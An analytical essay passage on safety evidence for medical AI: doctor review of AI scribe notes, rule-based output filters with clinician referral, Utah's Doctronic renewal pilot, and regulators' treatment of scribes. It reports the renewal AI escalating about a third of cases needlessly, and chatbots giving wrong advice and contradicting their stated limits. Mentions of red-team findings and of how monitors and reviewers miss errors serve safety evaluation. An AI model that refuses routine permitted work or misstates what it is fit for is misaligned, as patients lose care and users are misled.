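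A practice can measure the decline by planting known errors in some drafts, provided the software removes any the doctors miss before it files the notes. If doctors catch 14 out of 14, the practice can be 95% confident that they catch more than 80%, though a larger test that allows a few misses is fairer, as when testing the scribe itself. The practice should repeat the test after several months, ideally without announcing the date, because doctors may read more carefully if they expect it. To measure how many errors get through without planting any, it can also have a second clinician compare a random sample of filed notes with the recordings.

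If review is weak, telling doctors to be careful is unlikely to fix it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite work arguing that a reviewer needs the knowledge to recognise an error, enough mental space to look for it, the authority to reject the output and a real opportunity to step in. A practice could shorten the notes, allow time for checking, or have the doctor write down the diagnosis and any drug changes before the draft appears. It would need to repeat the test with planted errors for each change.

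### When the user is the only reviewer

A chatbot that advises the public has no clinician to check its answers, as Ramaswamy and colleagues stress about ChatGPT Health. The user has to supply the right information and judge the advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people do this. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might be involved and what care was needed. Participants used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

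| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a model did about as well at choosing the level of care and significantly better at naming a condition.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left things out. Of 30 sampled conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and users added details later in only 7 of those. Users also failed to pick out the good suggestions. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those on the users' final lists. When two users described symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

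Part of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any listed condition was relevant, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more would have had an advantage. The participants were also healthy people reading a script, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or worse than they did.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the user. The simulated users named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results for each scenario did not predict how real people did. A supplier therefore can't test with simulated users, at least of this kind, instead of real people.

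All three models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. A newer randomised study suggests that better design can prevent some of the loss. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google had 13,917 Fitbit app users discuss real symptoms with one of five versions of an assistant built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The four versions that asked follow-up questions were significantly more accurate than the one that let the user lead the conversation. Their five suggested diagnoses included the one the user later reported from a clinician in 72% to 78% of cases, depending on the style of interview.

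Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the assistant's diagnosis rather than what people decided to do. Their result is good evidence that a model can get better information out of users by asking for it, but not that users will then recognise good advice and act on it, which was the other point of failure in the experiment by Bean and colleagues.

### Rules that block or escalate

Software can do some of the reviewing. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) describes a system that checks a clinical model's output against 15 fixed rules before it reaches the user. One rule forbids the model from recommending treatment directly to a patient, and another blocks any action on the wrong patient's record. After most other violations, the model gets up to two chances to correct its answer. If it fails, the system can withhold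 the answer and refer the user to a clinician, or let the answer through.

The table shows how often a rule-breaking answer reached the user in 200 synthetic scenarios. The last column gives the share of answers the system delivered when it could refer cases to a clinician.

| Model | No rules | Rules with referral | Rules without referral | Delivered with referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
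| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 99.5% |

With referral to a clinician, all five models look safe. Without it, the remaining risk depends heavily on the model, mainly because only some models could repair their answers. Qwen's output was often too badly formatted for the repair step to use. A hospital therefore can't assume that a result for one model holds when the same rules are applied to another, or during a night shift when no clinician is available.

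The low rates with referral also depend on counting every withheld answer as safe. No clinician took part in these runs. The software replaced each withheld answer with a fixed message, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider. In practice, staff would have to handle those cases, which make up 485 of every 1,000 answers for Qwen and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Staff who receive hundreds of referrals a day may well start to skim them.

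Answers that follow the rules can also be harmful. In a larger test with Llama 3.1 70B, no rule violation reached the user in any of 2,935 scenarios when referral was available. Wu and colleagues then asked an emergency physician to judge a sample without knowing which answers the rules had allowed. Of 30 allowed answers, the physician considered 5 potentially harmful, 2 of them catastrophically so. The errors included a misread laboratory result and a missed neurological emergency. One physician's judgment of 30 answers can't give a precise rate of harm (the 95% confidence interval is 7% to 34%).

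Combining such rules with a doctor's review may help less than the separate figures suggest. Suppose the practice's scribe makes 1,000 major inventions a year, half of them obvious and half subtle. Doctors catch 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, or 60% overall, so 400 reach patients' records. The practice then installs a filter that removes all 500 obvious inventions. The remaining 500 are all subtle, so the doctors catch only 150 and 350 reach the records, rather than the 200 that would if doctors still caught 60%. The filter removes half of the scribe's inventions but reduces the number in the records by only an eighth, even if the doctors read as carefully as before.

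## What a supervised pilot shows: prescription renewals in Utah

In a supervised pilot, a system handles real patients' cases while people still check its decisions. Such a pilot can test things a mock consultation leaves out, such as what patients forget to mention. In Utah, an AI system made by Doctronic has handled prescription renewals since January 2026, and doctors, lawyers and state officials have argued publicly about what the results mean.

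### The waiver and the three phases

State and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. It did so for Doctronic in its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025. The state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals, or against a doctor who is named as the prescriber but never deals with the patient. The contract states that it is not an endorsement, and it leaves federal law in force.

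To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. A chatbot then asks about the condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. The AI can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a physician. It covers about 190 drugs, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants and blood thinners. It may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

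The contract sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts describe the phases differently. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reports that physicians will review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, so they would review more than 2,000 prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases. If physicians review 1,000 cases and find no serious error, the rule of three puts the rate of serious errors below 0.3%. With only 100 cases, the bound is 3%. The office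 can amend the plan in writing, so it should publish whichever version is in force.

In phase one, the contract also requires Doctronic to measure the share of requests that the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and whether the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Only physician agreement bears directly on safety. State officials have said that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two begins, but the contract sets no pass marks, so they will have to decide what counts as consistent after seeing the results.

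### The evidence at launch

The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reports that Doctronic's main evidence was a study by its founders and other researchers. The study compared the AI with clinicians on 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), these results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce and convinced the founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely.

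An agreement rate of 99.2% means four disagreements in 500 visits, so the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2%. The founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. Among 20,000 patients, those rates would mean about 40 to 400 disagreements.

The two agreement rates also suggest that matching the treatment plan was fairly easy. The diagnoses differed in about 95 visits but the plans in only four, so the researchers must have counted the plans as matching in at least 91 visits where the AI and the clinician disagreed on the diagnosis. That can be reasonable, because two different viral infections may both call for rest and fluids, but it makes the 99.2% agreement on plans less impressive.

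A bigger problem is that urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription. An urgent-care patient has a new complaint that the clinician has to diagnose. With a renewal, the question is whether a drug that suited the patient last year still does, which may depend on changes the patient cannot feel, such as worsening kidney function. The state has since accepted much of this reasoning. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) acknowledged that a patient's history over time matters most in long-term illness, and that emergency prescribing and chronic renewals are not interchangeable. The memo was about access to health records, but the point applies equally to Doctronic's study. Even 50 real renewal requests, with the patients' full records, would have been more relevant than the 500 urgent-care visits.

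### Five months of results

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the rest. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the other 31% overcautious.

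These percentages have different denominators, so the table converts them to cases per 100 requests.

| | Physician agreed with the AI | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| AI escalated | 19.3 | 8.7 | 28 |

The reviewers thought that about 26 of every 100 requests needed more than an automatic renewal (the 19.3 correct escalations plus the 6.5 renewals they questioned). The AI recommended renewal for 6.5 of those 26, so by the first reviewer's judgement it missed one in four. The 91% figure doesn't show this because most requests were straightforward. The AI did distinguish straightforward requests from doubtful ones to some extent, since the physicians had doubts about 9% of the requests it recommended for renewal, compared with 69% of those it escalated.

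Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher agreement rate of 97%, which counts the recommended renewals that satisfied at least one of two physicians. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case and usually considered the request unnecessary. By that measure, the AI missed about one in ten of the cases that needed more information. However, the second physician seems to have reviewed only the renewals that the first questioned, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fair check would also have sent the second physician a sample of the renewals that the first had approved.

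Neither account gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 requests, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals, and the true share of such recommendations that physicians would question could be from about 5% to 14%. The requests would also average 1.3 per drug, far too few to show how the AI handles any one drug.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, but the state has described overcaution as "appropriate and welcome". A looser system would approve some of the 8.7 requests that were escalated needlessly, but it would probably also approve some of the 19.3 that were escalated correctly. The evidence from the first five months would then apply to an older version of the system.

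### Why agreement is not a patient outcome

The physicians who reviewed these renewals worked for Doctronic, which is a conflict of interest. But even independent physicians would have had trouble spotting some errors, because the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient asks to renew metformin, a diabetes drug that the body clears through the kidneys. Her kidneys have worsened since her last prescription, but she doesn't know, so she can't tell the AI. The AI recommends renewal, the physician agrees, and the case counts as a success.

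The office's memo lists what a pharmacy database may leave out, including lab results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, a recent pregnancy and hospital discharge summaries. The agreement rate shows how often a physician missing the same information would have made the same decision. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging evidence about how the AI reasons from the information it has, but it does not show that the information was sufficient.

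Patients' health during phase one can't show how the AI would do alone either, because a physician approved every renewal that reached a pharmacy. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. That is mild evidence that the AI and the physicians together renew prescriptions safely.

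This evidence is mild partly because harm could easily go unreported. The contract requires Doctronic to report any bad outcome it learns of. But a patient who starts bleeding while taking a blood thinner will go to a hospital, which may never find out who renewed the prescription. To measure outcomes, somebody would have to follow up with the patients or link the renewals to hospital records.

The office's status page also mentions a third-party red-team report that found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate attacks. The office considers harm to typical users unlikely and points to hard stops that prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. The security company Mindgard has also red-teamed Doctronic's AI, and was told in reply to its findings that it had tested a different system from the one in the pilot. That could be a good reply, since Doctronic also runs a health chatbot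 for the public that the waiver does not cover, but it depends on how much the two systems have in common. The state could settle this by letting outside testers attack the renewal service itself.

### The call to suspend the pilot

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that each refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions, and that without that review patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

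The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician reviews every renewal in phase one, so the pilot already operates "safely at the standard of care". They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state can modify or cancel the pilot if Doctronic misses its safety benchmarks. In a footnote, they complained that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

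This is a good defence of phase one, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later phases. If the pilot is safe because a physician reviews every renewal, its safety so far can't justify removing that review.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe to use independently. It opposes any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence. It wants that evidence to cover wrongly approved and wrongly refused renewals, and any differences in how the AI treats underserved groups.

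The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed suspension and doubted even phase one's physician review, because busy physicians may rubber-stamp the AI's recommendations. The physicians questioned 9% of the recommended renewals in the five-month results, which is some evidence against that concern, but the results don't show whether they questioned the right ones. Public Citizen also proposed that boards require records of when clinicians override the AI. This would help, especially if the state also planted some unsuitable requests to see who notices them.

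The state's argument is stronger when it compares the pilot with current practice. According to its memo, a covering clinician often approves ordinary renewals from a queue with little individual review, and telehealth doctors often renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. Requiring Doctronic to obtain full health records would hold the AI to a higher standard than these services, and it might exclude many of the 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider.

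These comparisons are fair but loose. An emergency refill is a stopgap, and the memo acknowledges that a local pharmacist may know the patient's history and that precise national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited. The board and the state may both be right, because the board is describing what should happen at each renewal and the state is describing what usually happens.

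The benefits are uncertain too. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. He attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, including cost, but faster renewals would solve only some of those. In a New England Journal of Medicine passage reprinted in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, Gerke, Parikh and Cohen ask whether the pilot addresses a clinically meaningful problem. They accept that autonomous renewal may have benefits "in narrowly defined clinical contexts", according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*. After three months, the state said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

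Automatic renewal could also cause doctors to miss health problems. Mello (2026) points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that doctors use an expiring prescription to get patients in for a visit, where they can check for other problems. The contract requires a visit after a limited number of refills, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### What the critics changed

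The memo's least convincing argument is that full health records would add little because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine lab monitoring. The list included apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which all reduce clotting, and the memo proposes that patients have current lab results on file before Doctronic renews them. The list also included chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, for which the memo proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

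The office made these proposals after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly questioned particular drugs. It also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and requiring questions about bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner. It compromised on health records. Doctronic must encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, but patients may decline both.

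The memo also addressed liability, which Mello had raised. Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The later slides list one drug removed, better requirements for health records, and updated terms that clarify liability. In safety-case terms, the critics had found defeaters, and the state responded to several by changing the system or narrowing its use.

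It is unclear whether the pilot is legal under federal law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, told the Associated Press (2026) that it had not authorised any AI chatbots, and it has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Gerke told the University of Illinois News Bureau that the pilot might break a law that the FDA has so far chosen not to enforce. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026), published in the Journal of the American Medical Association, examines the FDA's role. The state's three phases matter more while the FDA stays out, because no federal reviewer is also checking the evidence.

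### The pilot by late 2026

When Mello wrote in March, there were no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own findings. The state has since published the five-month results and begun an independent review. Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one and mentioned the review, but gave no findings from it.

The contract lasts 12 months from its signing and allows one extension of up to 12 months. If the state counts from the signing, the contract ends in late October 2026, and the AI can authorise renewals in December only if the state has granted the extension. If the state counts from the January launch instead, Doctronic has until early December to ask for an extension. A decision to extend would be a natural time to publish the number of cases, the findings of the independent review and the pass marks for phase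 two.

### What each phase should require

A phased release is a good way to gather evidence if each phase tests what the next one will rely on. Utah's plan does this only partly, because phase one measures agreement while the later phases rely on the AI noticing problems by itself. The requirements below would come closer to doing this.

| Before | Evidence to require |
|---|---|
| Phase one | Tests on past renewal requests for the listed drugs, including patients whose records contain a reason to stop |
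| Phase two | A low rate of missed problems, as judged by independent physicians with full records |
| Phase three | Follow-up of phase two patients, and a comparison with ordinary renewals |

For phase two, the independent physicians should decide each case before they see the AI's answer, and the state should set the pass mark in advance. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the AI's approvals are errors with serious consequences, the state would need about 3,000 approvals without such an error. The 250 patients of phase one are far too few, but past requests could supply most of the cases. Phase two also needs a deadline for each review, so that a physician who finds a mistake in a blood thinner renewal can call the patient the next morning rather than a month later, when it may be too late.

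In phase three, physicians would miss most errors because they would review only a random 5–10% of renewals. If the AI handled 2,000 renewals a month and made a serious error in 1 of every 1,000, it would make two such errors a month, but physicians would see one only every five to ten months on average. They should therefore review every renewal of the riskiest drugs and sample the rest.

Before that phase begins, the state should know what happened to the patients in phase two. People who choose an AI service may differ from those who go to a doctor, so the best comparison would randomly assign willing patients to the AI service or a doctor. A pilot of this size could not detect a small change in deaths, as the Kenyan trial showed, but it could measure more common problems such as overdue blood tests, doses that no longer suit the patient, and days without medicine.

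Supporters of the pilot could object that nobody demands this much evidence from a doctor approving refills between appointments, which is a reason to measure the doctors too. The independent physicians could judge a few hundred ordinary renewals from Utah clinics in the same way, without knowing which ones the AI had handled. The state could then base its pass mark on the care patients would otherwise get.

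## How limits on use can be exploited

Utah's contract with Doctronic limits which drugs the AI may renew and forbids it to start new treatments. Every honest safety case needs such limits, because a developer can test only some of the ways people might use a system. A supplier that has tested its AI scribe only on consultations between two English speakers knows little about how well it works when there is an interpreter. If the safety case doesn't mention interpreters, a hospital may well assume that the supplier tested consultations with them too.

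A stated limit can also protect the supplier or deployer rather than the patient. Suppose a scribe makes a major invention in 1% of drafts from ordinary consultations and 20% of drafts from interpreted ones. A hospital files 50,000 notes a year, 4,000 of them from interpreted consultations, and its pass mark is 2 major inventions per 100 drafts.

| Limit on interpreted consultations | Inventions in ordinary drafts | Inventions in interpreted drafts | Rate the supplier reports |
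|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | 800 | 2.5% |
| Stated, and doctors follow it | 460 | 0 | 1% |
| Stated, but doctors ignore it | 460 | 800 | 1% |

The limit lets a failing scribe pass whether or not doctors follow it. If they follow it, the scribe never makes the 800 inventions, though the notes doctors write themselves will contain some errors. If they ignore it, the scribe still makes the 800 inventions, but the supplier's figures leave them out, and the supplier can tell an injured patient that the hospital broke the rules.

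### Wording the purpose to avoid regulation

Whether software counts as a medical device often depends on its intended purpose, so a maker may be able to escape regulation by describing that purpose carefully. The regulator's guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (MHRA, 29 July 2026), explains how this works for scribes in Great Britain.

British law defines a product's intended purpose by what the manufacturer says on its labels, in its instructions and in its promotional material. The product is a medical device if that purpose includes diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. It isn't a medical device merely because it is used in a clinic or contains a language model. The MHRA gives nine examples, and these four are the most useful here.

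| Example | What the product does | What the maker claims | Medical device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Summarises a consultation for a clinician to review | It helps with paperwork | No |
| 7 | The same | It "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes" | Yes |
| 6 | Summarises, and suggests diagnoses or treatments on request | It only summarises, though sales material discusses "insight generation" | Yes |
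| 8 | Saves the record and orders tests without a clinician's review | It decides on follow-up tests by itself | Yes |

The scribes in Examples 2 and 7 have identical functions, but the one in Example 7 counts as a medical device because of one sentence in its marketing. Its maker could take it out of device regulation by deleting that sentence, even though the scribe would keep making the same errors in the same clinics.

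It makes some sense to regulate a product by the claims made about it. A claim can itself increase the risk, because a doctor who has read that an AI scribe guides diagnosis may rely on its notes more than a doctor who thinks it only transcribes. And if the law ignored claims and considered only where people use a product, it would cover every word processor in a hospital.

But the test depends more on what the maker claims than on the hazards. Three of the four hazards on the imaginary practice's list (an invented fact, an important omission and a note in the wrong record) can come from a scribe that only summarises, even if its maker claims nothing about diagnosis. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a patient in England whose test result read "null demyelination". A scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient heard that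 they had demyelination, the nerve damage behind multiple sclerosis.

In Example 6, the maker states that its product only summarises, but users can ask for "generated insights" that include suggested diagnoses and treatments. An on-screen warning says the feature is not meant to replace traditional methods of diagnosis. The MHRA still counts the product as a medical device. It does not accept a general disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" if the maker makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. It also ranks warnings as the lowest level of risk reduction, for makers to consider only after changing the design or adding other protections.

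A maker therefore can't advertise a diagnostic feature and disown it in the small print. The position is less clear when a model adds a diagnosis that nobody asked for. The MHRA accepts that unintended outputs do not by themselves give a product a new purpose, but it expects makers to design products that behave consistently with the stated one. The law firm Bristows points out in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)* that the regulator has no jurisdiction over software that isn't a medical device, so the consequences of ignoring this expectation are uncertain.

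Bristows suggests that the MHRA might treat a maker's failure to limit what its product does as an implied medical claim, which would bring the product under device law. Alternatively, it suggests, the maker might be in breach of DCB0129, the English standard for manufacturers, and lose its right to supply the NHS. Unless the authorities adopt one of these readings, a scribe that sometimes accidentally adds a diagnosis could face lighter rules than one whose maker openly offers diagnosis and has to show that it works.

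### The physicians' objection and the case for the guidance

The Royal College of Physicians (RCP), a professional body for doctors, objects that similar products could face different rules because of how their makers market them rather than how they function in practice. In its view, a scribe that chooses what to put in a summary is already judging what matters, and it is hard to deny that this is decision support "in all but name". The RCP also expects individual clinicians and hospital trusts to bear more of the blame for a bad note than they would under device regulation.

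In Asgari and colleagues' audit, the model's notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major inventions, which supports the point about choosing what to include. A full transcript mostly avoids such omissions, but the MHRA gives the same answer for a scribe that only transcribes (its Example 1) as for one that summarises.

The regulator's case is partly practical. According to National Health Executive, the regulator argues that clear rules will speed up the adoption of lower-risk tools and give clinicians more time with patients, while products that support diagnosis or treatment stay regulated. The trade association techUK, which represents Britain's technology companies, makes a similar case in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026). It describes most scribes as administrative tools and the earlier policy of treating them as devices as a cautious interim position.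 It also objects to applying identical requirements to a scribe and to an algorithm that reads medical images.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because device law already sorts products by risk and nobody had proposed to treat scribes like imaging algorithms. The MHRA explains that an approved body must certify devices in Class IIa and above, while software that no stricter rule covers belongs in Class I. According to the Royal College of Physicians, suppliers previously needed only Class I registration to join the NHS registry of scribes.

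The same fact weakens the RCP's position, because Class I registration never required an outside body to check a scribe's accuracy. The guidance removed a fairly limited protection, although device makers do have legal duties to monitor their products and report serious incidents.

techUK adds that hospitals remain free to buy only scribes with device status. This freedom may be worth little. If a scribe is a device only when it has a medical purpose, a supplier could satisfy such a hospital only by claiming one, as in Example 7.

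The RCP seems to be right about where the risk is, and the MHRA about the current law. If so, the mismatch should be fixed by changing the legal definition rather than by interpreting it more broadly in guidance.

### What happened in Australia

In Australia, the stated purpose of some AI scribes has differed from what they actually do. The country's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) doesn't count a scribe as a medical device if it only turns conversations into written records and adds no clinical content. According to The Medical Republic's *How did AI scribes slip through the TGA loophole?*, many scribes were missing from the national device register because their suppliers maintained that the products only transcribed, summarised and did other paperwork.

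Rheumatology Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review* quotes a July 2025 report in which the regulator, the TGA, found that scribes frequently provided diagnoses and treatment options and were "potentially being supplied in breach of the Act". The products therefore did more than their suppliers said. This doesn't show that anyone chose the wording to avoid the rules, and the TGA later allowed that some suppliers might never have considered that the rules applied to them.

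### Telling the user to check

A safety case that relies on users to catch errors needs evidence that they do. Telling users in the manual to check the output doesn't show that they will catch errors, but it makes any error they miss look like their fault.

On the day the guidance came out, the heads of the MHRA and NHS England's digital service wrote to health service leaders. In their letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), they said that users remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving anything a scribe generates before relying on it for patient care. They also asked boards to provide training and consider automation bias. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates still objected to the guidance because it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not learned how to assess.

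In Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026), Tim Cooper, a family doctor and a clinical director at the scribe maker Heidi, argues that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically, not more regulation. Training may well help, but it is also the solution that requires the least from a supplier, because the product stays the same and most of the burden falls on hospitals, in doctors' time. A supplier that relies on training in its safety case should show that trained doctors catch more planted errors than untrained ones.

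The job of checking can even fall to the patient. Stanciuc reports a warning from Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, that errors may persist in patients' records if the patients don't catch them. One of the 27 AI scribes in use in the English health service recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A patient can easily spot a drug she has never taken, but she is much less likely to notice that a missing word has reversed the meaning of a test result.

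In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline tried to make a customer responsible for checking its chatbot's answer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. According to the chatbot on the airline's website, a customer who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid full fare for two flights, and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the discount.

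Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. Air Canada also argued that the correct policy was elsewhere on the website, but the tribunal found that the airline had not explained why customers should have to double-check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

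The Air Canada decision is only weak evidence that disclaimers don't work. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a clear warning would have protected the airline. Other courts also don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decisions.

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity website to help business owners with city rules, promising "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". In March 2024, journalists found that the chatbot wrongly told businesses they could take a cut of workers' tips and refuse cash. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the city left the chatbot running but changed the page around it. The page had carried a note that the chatbot might produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The city revised the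 page to describe the chatbot as a beta product, advise users always to double-check its answers, and tell them not to use those answers as legal or professional advice.

This limit excluded most of what the city had built the chatbot for, such as telling a shopkeeper whether she may legally refuse cash. The chatbot also contradicted the limit by answering yes when a reporter asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice.

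Besides adding warnings, the city improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). It also made visitors accept the chatbot's limitations before using it. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in 2026, called it "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026. For nearly two years after the journalists' findings, business owners had to judge for themselves which answers were right.

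### Treating whatever isn't banned as allowed

Suppose a hospital has 12 kinds of clinic. The supplier tested its scribe in three of them, and its instructions ban use in two others, the emergency department and the children's clinic. That leaves seven where the scribe is neither tested nor banned. A manager who reads only the bans may conclude that it is suitable for those seven too, and the supplier can sell it to all of them without ever claiming that it is safe there.

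A short list of bans may even increase confidence in the uses it leaves out, because it looks as if someone considered every use and found only two problems. Lawyers call this inference *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, which means that mentioning one thing implies the exclusion of others. The inference is reasonable when whoever wrote the list considered everything, but the team behind a safety case has usually considered only what it had time to test.

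The argument for this route relies on how people tend to read lists, not on a documented deployment. The MHRA guards against a similar misreading of its guidance by stating that its examples are illustrative rather than exhaustive. Utah's contract is harder to misread this way because it lists the drugs the AI may renew, so any drug that nobody considered is excluded.

### Citing the case for uses it never tested

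When people repeat part of a safety case, it is usually the conclusion. Suppose a hospital approves an AI scribe for its dermatology clinic. The supplier's salesperson truthfully tells the psychiatric unit next door that the hospital has already approved the product. The unit's manager doesn't ask for the safety case, which excludes mental health consultations. If a patient comes to harm, the supplier can point to that exclusion, even though it used the approval to make the sale.

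This example is invented, but companies and researchers do use evidence from one setting in another. Doctronic supported its renewal service with a study of urgent-care visits, and researchers writing about AI therapy have cited Asgari and colleagues' error rate from mock visits to a family doctor.

This can happen without anyone lying. Each person in the chain repeats a true statement but leaves out one more condition, and the person who finally relies on it may never have seen the conditions. A buyer can prevent this by asking which of its own patients resemble those in the tests.

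### Adding features after approval

A product can also gain uses that its safety case does not cover. The MHRA observes that flexible AI technology lets makers add complex uses quickly, and that a product may reach the market without a medical purpose and acquire one later. It asks makers to check whether device law applies each time they change the product. Australia's regulator, the TGA, similarly tells suppliers in *Digital Scribes* to assess every new feature and to register any new device function before supplying it.

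Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports the results of the Australian review, which show how much products had changed. The TGA identified about 100 suppliers, received 40 replies to a voluntary survey, and then examined the 12 most widely used scribes.

| Regulator's view of the product | Scribes |
|---|---|
| Includes functions likely to make it a medical device | 8 |
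| Needs more information | 2 |
| Unlikely to be a medical device | 2 |

The TGA noted that suppliers had originally designed and marketed many AI scribes for transcription, documentation and administrative tasks. By August 2026 it was moving to take compliance action against suppliers whose scribes worked as medical devices without approval, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns*.

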